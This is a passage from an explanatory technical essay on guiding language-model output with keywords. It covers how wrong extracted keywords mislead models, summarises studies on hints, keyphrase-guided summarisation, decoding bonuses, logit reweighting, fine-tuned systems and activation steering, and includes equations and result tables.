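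All five models are long out of date, and newer ones may do much better. The task also differs from writing a story. A story about a storm is wrong only for this user, unlike a false statement, which is wrong for everybody.

### Does an obedient model recover less often?

The invented figures assume that a model which follows correct keywords more closely also recovers less often from wrong ones. There is a simple argument for this. Suppose that without a keyword the model would write about the intended subject with probability $p$, and about one other subject the rest of the time. If a keyword multiplies the odds of its own subject by $m$, then:

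$$\frac{c}{1-c} = m\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A larger $m$ raises $c$ and lowers $r$, while a larger $p$ raises both, so more information about the intent helps whether the keyword is right or wrong. The loose model in the table corresponds to $p = 0.5$ and $m = 2.3$, and the obedient one to $p = 0.62$ and $m = 31$.

The argument requires $m$ to be the same for right and wrong keywords, and an experiment with hints suggests that something similar happens in small models. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was a particular right or wrong option. They tested three models with two to three billion parameters, mostly collecting 500 answers to each version of a question. On average, a hint multiplied the odds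 of its option by about the same factor whether the model gave that option a 10% or a 90% chance without the hint, although the effect varied a lot between questions. Hints from a professor had more influence than hints from a friend, which had no more influence than hints from a dog.

A sensible reader would make $m$ depend on how reliable the source is. If a source picks the right one of four options with probability $a$, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, Bayes' rule gives:

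$$m = \frac{3a}{1-a}$$

A hint from a source that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 27. A source that is right 25% of the time should leave those odds unchanged, and one that is never right should reduce them to zero. In the two models tested this way, hints clearly raised the odds of the suggested option even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25% or zero. Both models lowered an option's odds when the prompt said directly that it was not the answer, but they did not treat a suggestion from an always-wrong source as equivalent to that statement.

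Other results suggest that the trade-off between following keywords and being accurate is not fixed. With sound keywords, the five models in *Chaos with Keywords* were within eight points of each other in accuracy, but with misleading keywords they ranged from 9% to 51%. When GPT-3.5 first wrote out background information about each pair of keywords, its accuracy rose from 51% to 72% on misleading sets and from 84% to 94% on sound ones. A model can also include every keyword from a misleading set in a true sentence, such as "Messi did not win the Golden Boot at the 2014 World Cup."

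*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gives figures for larger models on medical questions. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini chose the hinted answer 99% to 100% of the time when the hint was right. When it was wrong, the rates were lower and varied more, at 80% for Claude, 74% for ChatGPT and 85% for Gemini. The models seldom questioned the hint. Claude mentioned a wrong hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

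The assumption is therefore reasonable when a model follows its keywords more closely only because it gives them more weight. It fails when the model compares the keywords with other information. For a real system, it is safer to measure $r$ than to infer it from $c$. This can be done by supplying wrong keywords on purpose and counting the texts that still fit the request. Even if the trade-off is real, following the keywords closely usually gives better results. With the invented figures, the loose model would do better only if the extractor chose the wrong keyword more than 53% of the time.

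### Sending the source text with the keywords

A model that receives the full request along with the keywords can compare the two. Much of the work on keyphrase-guided summaries provides both, since the model needs the article anyway. Xu, Karim and colleagues trained a small keyphrase extractor and added its phrases to the prompt, usually with an instruction to "consider" including them. This raised Claude Instant's ROUGE-1 score by 4.1 points on average over four collections. Human checkers found 52% of the expected facts in its news summaries, compared with 44% without the phrases.

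A bad keyword can cause an error in a summary even when the model has the full source text. In one test conversation, Kim is going to Seoul and a friend asks her to bring back kimchi. She replies that the other people on the plane would kill her. The extractor returned "kimchi" as a keyphrase, and Mistral 7B, which was also given the whole conversation, wrote that the travellers would bring some back. Without the keyphrases, its summary didn't mention kimchi.

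Mistral tended to include every phrase it was given, and its summaries agreed less well with the source with the phrases than without them in all four collections. Claude Instant was better at keeping to the requested length, and its summaries agreed better with the source with the phrases in three of the four. This fits the idea that a model that follows keywords more closely recovers less well from wrong ones, though the two models differ in many other ways.

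In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (2023), Li, Peng and colleagues had a small model write keywords for each article, then gave ChatGPT the article and the keywords. One article is about Vlad Tarasov, who skied down a rubbish-filled heap of cleared snow in Boston. The keywords included "Vlad Tarasov" but also "65 inches", "$30 an hour" and "volunteers". ChatGPT wrote one sentence about Tarasov's run and a second, off the subject, about the record snowfall and the pay for shovelling it. The human summary mentions neither the snowfall figure nor the pay. Yet the ROUGE-1 score rose from 37.6 without keywords to 46.9 with them, because the first sentence used more of the human summary's words.

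The same researchers then trained the small model with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for ChatGPT's ROUGE scores and for each keyword that occurred in the human summary, with a small penalty for each one that didn't. Both the share of correct keywords and ROUGE-1 rose during training. GPT-4 compared 500 of the resulting summaries with ones made without keywords and judged them closer to the human version in 255 cases and further away in 222, a difference that could be due to chance.

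None of these studies compared keywords alone with keywords plus the source, so they don't show how much the source text helps. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) offers indirect evidence from programming. Two kinds of faulty wording lowered models' success on HumanEval, a test with short task descriptions, by 11.8% and 7.1%. On LiveCodeBench, whose descriptions give the same information in several forms, the net effect was close to zero because many gains and losses cancelled out. A keyword can still mislead a model even inside a full description. On 47 problems the faulty wording consistently helped, mainly because it removed technical terms that had prompted the model to reproduce a memorised but wrong solution.

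Sending the source is still the obvious first step, because it requires little extra text and the model can use it to recover from a wrong keyword. The request about the grandmother is only 42 words long, so there is little reason to replace it with three keywords.

### Warnings and worked examples

RRV and colleagues tried several ways to help models with misleading keywords. One was a warning at the end of the prompt that the keywords might lead to misleading conclusions. Another was six worked examples, half of them with misleading keywords and a correct statement. The models could also write down what they knew about each pair of keywords, or receive web search results. The table shows the share of true statements:

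| Model | No help | Warning | Worked examples | Own knowledge | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.4% | 71.6% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% | 61.2% | 61.6% | 61.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.2% | 7.2% | 60.6% | 49.4% | 49.6% |
| Orca 2 13B | 21.6% | 18.2% | 46.4% | 57.6% | 50.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 53.0% | 33.4% | 27.0% |

The warning helped two models and made the other three worse. Worked examples helped all five. They did little harm when the keywords were sound, with the largest drop being from 82% to 74%, or four statements out of 50. Guo and colleagues also found that warnings not to trust a quoted source weakened its influence without removing it. Many of the corrected statements simply denied the false claim, and models rarely left out the misleading keyword. A denial is fine for a fact about football, but the grandmother's family would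 have little use for a story saying that the storm of 1962 did not happen.

### Choosing, dropping and confirming keywords

Marking one keyword as the main subject should help a model that gives correct keywords too little weight. None of these experiments tested such a mark, although summarisers in earlier work sometimes focused better with a sentence about the topic than with a list of words. But the extractor may mark the wrong word. For example, if the mark raised the loose model's $c$ from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowered its $r$ from 0.3 to 0.2, the on-intent rate would rise from 62% to 68% with 20% extraction errors, but would not change with 50% errors.

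A confidence threshold drops keywords that the extractor is unsure about. Whether this helps depends on how the system performs without them. Let $b$ be the on-intent rate with no keyword and $q$ the probability that a keyword is right. Using the keyword is better if:

$$q\,c + (1-q)\,r > b, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{b-r}{c-r}$$

If the system gets 60% of texts right without keywords, the obedient model should use only keywords that are at least 59% likely to be right, and the loose model only those above 75%. This works only if the extractor's probabilities are accurate. A strict threshold may also leave too few keywords, and Li, Peng and colleagues saw no reliable improvement when the keywords were accurate but very few. Telling the model each keyword's probability doesn't replace the threshold, because the small models in the hint experiment used a stated accuracy badly.

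Another option is to choose keywords from a fixed list, though a program can still pick the wrong entry for a particular text. *A Survey of Knowledge-Enhanced Text Generation* (2020) therefore overstates the benefit when it argues that a fixed list guarantees the keywords' quality because it contains no irrelevant words. A fixed list also leaves out any good keyword that nobody thought to add, as the survey points out, and "grandmother" might well be one.

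Asking the user addresses the error directly. If a user corrects nine out of ten wrong keywords, $e$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the obedient model's on-intent rate rises from 79% to 96%. The loose model's rate rises only from 62% to 69%, because most of its failures don't come from extraction. In the system by Kumar and colleagues for people with ALS, the user can also edit the suggested reply. In an automatic test, the model included the requested keyword in only 69% of its replies, so checking the reply is useful even when the keyword is correct. Participants in a trial edited the reply in 60 of 121 exchanges. They were paid online workers, and people who type with their eyes would find each correction much more tiring.

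### Checking against the request

A check that compares the text with the keywords cannot detect an extraction error. In the obedient system, 20.6% of texts miss the user's intent, including 19% that follow a wrong keyword. If those 19% are about the wrong keyword, they all pass, so the check catches at most the other 1.6%. The check has to use the original request, so "Is this a story about the user's grandmother?" is a better question than "Does it contain 'storm'?" A person or a second model must answer it, but model judges can be too lenient, as earlier comparisons with exact checks showed.

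Removing a keyword can also help identify wrong answers when no oracle keywords are available. Tong and colleagues find the phrase that most affects a model's choice between two candidate answers, remove it and let the model answer again. Wrong answers often changed to right ones, while right answers tended to become uncertain. On questions about scientists for which the model had the necessary knowledge, the method would rank a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 91.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A keyword's strength alone did not identify wrong answers, because single keywords had slightly more influence on right answers than on wrong ones.

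Nobody has shown that this works for stories, which don't have two candidate answers. A comparable test would be to remove "storm", generate again from the full request and the remaining keywords, and check whether the grandmother becomes the story's subject.

If the text fails the check, the system should extract the keywords again before it writes a new text. With a wrong keyword, each new attempt by the obedient model has a 5% chance of fitting the request, so five independent attempts have only a 23% chance of producing at least one text that does. With the right keyword, a single attempt has a 98% chance.

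## Prompting compared with other ways of controlling the output

Choosing better keywords, writing out the full request and trying again all leave the model unchanged. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can also raise the probabilities of chosen words, train the model to follow keywords, or alter its internal states while it writes. All three take more work than typing a keyword, and most chatbots don't offer them.

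### Raising the probabilities of chosen words

A keyword in a prompt affects later tokens only through what the model learned in training. A decoding method changes their probabilities directly. In K2T, short for Keyword2Text, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, give each candidate word a bonus that depends on how close its meaning is to the keyword's:

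$$\text{score}'(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda \max\big(0,\ \cos(\gamma(y_t), \gamma(k))\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ gives a word's GloVe vector. The cosine is 1 for the keyword itself and near zero for unrelated words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the probability, so with $\lambda = 5$ and invented similarities to "lighthouse", the bonus works like this (before the program rescales the probabilities to sum to one):

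| Candidate | Similarity | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 1.0 | 148 |
| harbour | 0.6 | 20 |
| grandmother | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| invoice | −0.1 | 1 |

An ideal method would multiply the probability of each possible next word by the chance that the finished text will fit the keyword if that word is chosen. K2T instead uses the similarity between the word's GloVe vector and the keyword's, which needs no classifier but doesn't take the text so far into account. GloVe also has only one vector per spelling, so a bonus for "log" raises the probability of words about timber as well as words about records.

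To guarantee that every keyword appears, K2T raises $\lambda$ as the text grows:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0\, e^{c\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{t - s}{(T - s) - m}$$

Here $t$ is the current position, $s$ is the position of the last keyword to appear, $T$ is the maximum length and $m$ is the number of keywords still missing. So $r$ is the share of the available space that the text has used since the last keyword. $\lambda_0$ is the starting strength and $c$ controls its growth. When the remaining space is just enough for the missing keywords, $\lambda$ becomes infinite and forces them in. The program also blocks the token that ends the text until every keyword has appeared.

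Pascual and colleagues first tested fixed strengths, without the guarantee. GPT-2 had to write 90 tokens containing five unrelated words. Perplexity measures how surprising another language model finds the text (lower is usually better), and repetition is the share of four-token sequences that occur more than once:

| Words that received a bonus | $\lambda$ | Keywords included | Perplexity | Repetition |
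|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6% | 35 | 2.4% |
| Keywords only | 10 | 52% | 47 | 7.2% |
| Keywords only | 20 | 84% | 226 | 33.0% |
| Keywords and related words | 10 | 73% | 45 | 8.7% |
| Keywords and related words | 20 | 95% | 99 | 13.4% |

Promoting related words worked better than promoting the keywords alone, probably because the related words created places where the keywords fitted. With the guarantee, every keyword appeared, and perplexity was 58 at the best starting strength. The paper concludes that forcing the words in doesn't harm fluency, but its evidence comes from news articles whose keywords belonged together. For unrelated words, a rise in perplexity from 35 to 58 is a real loss of fluency.

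For one set of keywords, "guide", "jump", "eight", "row" and "settle", K2T produced a plausible paragraph of advice for people new to rowing. The paragraph is about only one of the five, "row", which appears only as "rowers". K2T stops promoting a word once it has appeared, so it guarantees that each keyword is included but not that the text is about it.

K2T can guarantee that the keywords appear in the output, which no prompt can do. However, it requires access to the model's token scores and may make the text less fluent. The guarantee matters less than it did in 2021, because current models include nearly every word on a long list, and the divide-and-conquer method can add missing words through prompts alone.

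### Promoting a whole topic

*Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization* applies the same idea to the topics in NEWTS. Logits are the scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. The method raises the logits of the 25 words most strongly associated with a topic, including their variant forms, and the paper tests three ways of raising them.

Constant shift adds the same number to every topic word's score. Adding 10 multiplies a word's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling. Moderate shifts increased topical focus and left most quality measures stable, but above 10 the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words.

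Factor scaling multiplies the scores of topic words, so the direction of the effect depends on whether the scores are positive or negative. Gemma's scores are mostly negative, so doubling them makes the topic words less likely. Even with a suitable factor, summaries that focused more on the topic were generally worse.

Threshold selection worked best. It changes the score $s_i$ of a topic word only if the model already gives that word a probability $p_i$ of at least $\theta$:

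$$s_i' = \begin{cases} \max(s) + \beta & \text{if } p_i \geq \theta \\ s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ is a small extra bonus. A topic word that was already plausible becomes the most likely next word, while one that would make no sense there stays unlikely. Lowering $\theta$ steadily increased topical focus with no meaningful loss of quality.

Listing the 25 words in the prompt also worked, roughly doubling the topic scores. But it lowered the quality of the summaries, probably because the models tended to begin by restating the instruction. These restatements contained topic words, so they may also have inflated the topic scores.

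Threshold selection therefore appears to increase focus without this loss of quality, but the evidence is limited. The topic scores largely count the same words that the method promotes, a problem *FUDGE* avoided by scoring with held-out words. The threshold-selection experiments also used only 25 or 50 articles per setting and two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and nobody read the summaries to judge their topics.

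### Training a model to take keywords

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. CTRLsum learned to follow keywords through fine-tuning on articles with extracted keywords added at the start.

As a comparison for K2T, Pascual and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write stories from keywords, using training stories that each had five of their own keywords placed in front. Training took about 26 hours on one graphics card. It made the model likely to use new keywords but didn't guarantee it. In 20 test stories, the fine-tuned model included 72% of the keywords, while K2T included all of them.

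C-BART, another fine-tuned system, comes much closer to guaranteeing that the keywords appear in the output. It starts with a draft that contains them and revises that draft by inserting and replacing words, so it only has to keep the keywords.

Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tested C-BART and 11 other systems under the same conditions. Earlier papers had each used their own data and classifiers, which made their results hard to compare. Four of the systems could take keywords, and each had to continue a given text using a set of four words, such as "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server":

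| System | At least one keyword | All four keywords | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-BART | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% | 289 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, plain request | 89.8% | 27.6% | 2.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, with two examples | 62.5% | 17.7% | 2.4 |
| Falcon 40B, plain request | 63.6% | 28.8% | 1.5 |
| Falcon 40B, with two examples | 77.1% | 27.0% | 3.1 |

BOLT, a decoding method, takes nearly five minutes because it adjusts its token bonuses repeatedly for each text. It almost always included at least one keyword but seldom all four, so it would have tied with C-BART if any keyword had counted as a success.

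When simply asked to include four keywords, LLaMA-2 covered about 60% of them. If its misses had been independent, about 97% of its texts would have contained at least one keyword and 13% all four. The actual figures were 90% and 28%, so the misses were clustered, and texts with all four keywords or none were more common than chance would produce.

C-BART included every keyword, but its text was less fluent. It scored 9.7 on a fluency measure that corrects for rare words and length, compared with 13.2 for LLaMA-2 with a plain request. Nobody rated the texts by hand, so it is hard to know how bad this difference would look to a reader.

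Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose models. Their comparison is good evidence about C-BART, but it is poor evidence about prompting today because the two prompted models date from 2023 and GPT-5.5 has since included 99% of 5,000 listed words. Ashok and Póczos had already found prompting better on most tasks, though with different models and tests.

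The specialised systems Prior CTG and GeDi also did better on topic control, producing on-topic texts 84% of the time, compared with 56% for LLaMA-2 with a plain request. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news articles that GeDi's developers had also used to test its topic control. The classifiers may have been more likely to label a text on-topic if it resembled those articles.

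Some published results also changed sharply in the re-evaluation. The score for DExperts, which controls sentiment, fell from 95% in its original paper to 51%. With only two sentiments, a system with no control would score about 50%, so a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely as a fault in the method.

Fine-tuning's remaining advantage over prompting is that a small model can do one narrow job quickly and cheaply. C-BART needs about 2 gigabytes of memory, while LLaMA-2 70B needs 138. The drawbacks are that the small model has to be trained, is much less flexible than a chatbot, and may learn from keywords that were extracted incorrectly.

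### Adding a concept to the model's internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers during generation to bring out a concept. The simplest version, difference-in-means, works as follows:

1. Collect texts that express the concept and texts that don't.
2. Run the model on both groups and record its activations $h$ at one layer.
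3. Subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first, which gives a steering vector $v$.
4. During generation, add a multiple of $v$ to the activations at that layer.

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the text away from the concept. The prompt doesn't have to mention the concept.

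Sparse autoencoders are another source of steering vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions are called features. The network learns them without labels, and a language model usually labels them afterwards based on the texts that activate them. To steer towards lighthouses, a developer looks for a feature with a suitable label and adds its direction to the activations.

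### A test with 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. It uses two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with one task for each of two layers per model. Each task has 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Some concepts are simple, while others are as awkward as "references to rental services and associated equipment".

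For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with it. GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how closely it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any score is zero, $H$ counts as zero. The ordinary average would be much more forgiving:

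| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, concept fits naturally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good answer, clumsy mention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Good answer, concept absent | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Concept replaces the answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |

A response that mentions the concept clumsily can still score three-quarters of the maximum. In one example, the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and the instruction was to explain natural selection. The prompted model compared evolution to an artist chiselling a sculpture and scored 1, 2 and 2, or 1.5 overall. The model steered with a sparse autoencoder described natural selection as a successful event, praised the participants' enthusiasm, and scored 1, 1 and 2, or 1.2 overall.

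The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can work a concept into an answer about something else. A user who types "lighthouse" to get a story about one wants the concept to be the main subject. A response that made it the main subject would score lower on this benchmark if it no longer answered the instruction.

These are the average scores for the main methods, out of 2:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Overall |
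|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains small changes to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

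Prompting ranked first overall, but only because of its lead on the larger model, since it tied with LoReFT on the smaller one. If every answer had scored either 1.5 or 0, prompting would have succeeded about 72% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and the sparse autoencoder about 11%.

The winning prompts were full instructions, sometimes with examples, that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each concept. They told the model to bring the concept in even where it "seems out of context". A bare keyword might well have done worse. The fine-tuned models learned each concept from only 72 examples, and full fine-tuning covered just 20 concepts.

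For the activation methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths and used half of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose as steering got stronger and then fell.

Activations were more useful for recognising a concept than for producing it. Difference-in-means was slightly better than a prompted judge at separating texts with a concept from texts without it, scoring 0.94 to the judge's 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

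### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

Part of the sparse autoencoders' poor result came from bad labels, as Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). If a feature labelled "lighthouse" really responds to tall buildings, adding it won't produce lighthouses. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active on most posts with the tag and few others, and kept the best matches.

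With these labels, sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B scored about as well as LoRA on several forums. They nearly matched prompting at including the concept, but prompting scored higher overall.

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's published score, which came from the original, more awkward concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the new concepts were probably easier, and LoRA might have improved with them too.

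The examples show that a successful answer can still be odd. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it didn't follow the instruction.

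The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made mistakes. Steering with an "ornithology" feature produced a biography of Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches, but the judge scored it 0 on whether it included the concept. Errors like this could make the method look less effective than it is. However, the researchers couldn't get the method to work well on Llama-3.1-8B, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for studying models than for running products.

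### Steering the topic of a summary

Activation steering looks better when the concept is a property of the whole text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested difference-in-means vectors on summaries with 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For each of the 50 topics in NEWTS, they built a vector by contrasting its description with those of the other 49. These are the results for the smallest Llama model, with positive sentiment for comparison:

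| Method | Topic score | Sentiment (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Prompt that requests the property | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Steering at strength 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as a prompt. At strength 2, it did far better, but on larger models the two methods did equally well because prompting improved more with model size.

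Beyond strength 2, quality fell sharply. The models first made up facts that fit the requested property, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then repeated words associated with it. At strength 5, even the topic scores dropped. Strong steering reduced quality less in larger models. Prompting barely affected quality here, unlike in the logit reweighting study, so its effect probably depends on the model and the wording.

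Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. Braun and colleagues needed a steering strength of about 1.5 to shift the sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries by about 0.5, but a strength of only 0.5 when they added a matching prompt. The combination also made the damage worse at high strengths, so it helps mainly by allowing a lower strength. Another variant skipped steering whenever the activations already fitted the target, which reduced the damage but weakened control.

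Unlike a prompt, activation steering has a numerical setting for strength. This could help with miscalibration, since "slightly" and "much" are vague, but the effect doesn't increase evenly with the setting. Topic scores changed little between −1 and 1 and more steeply outside that range. Side effects on the other measured properties were small, except that steering towards toxic language also made summaries more negative. Activation steering requires access to the model's internals and a set of contrasting examples for each property (100 pairs for sentiment), and it risks introducing invented facts.

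An average improvement can also hide many failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, found that steering Llama-2-7B moved about a third of its answers in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The method worked best when the differences between the paired examples all pointed roughly the same way. A developer who wants a vector for "melancholy" can check this before generating any text. If each pair of melancholy and cheerful examples differs in its own direction, steering with the average of those differences will probably be unreliable.
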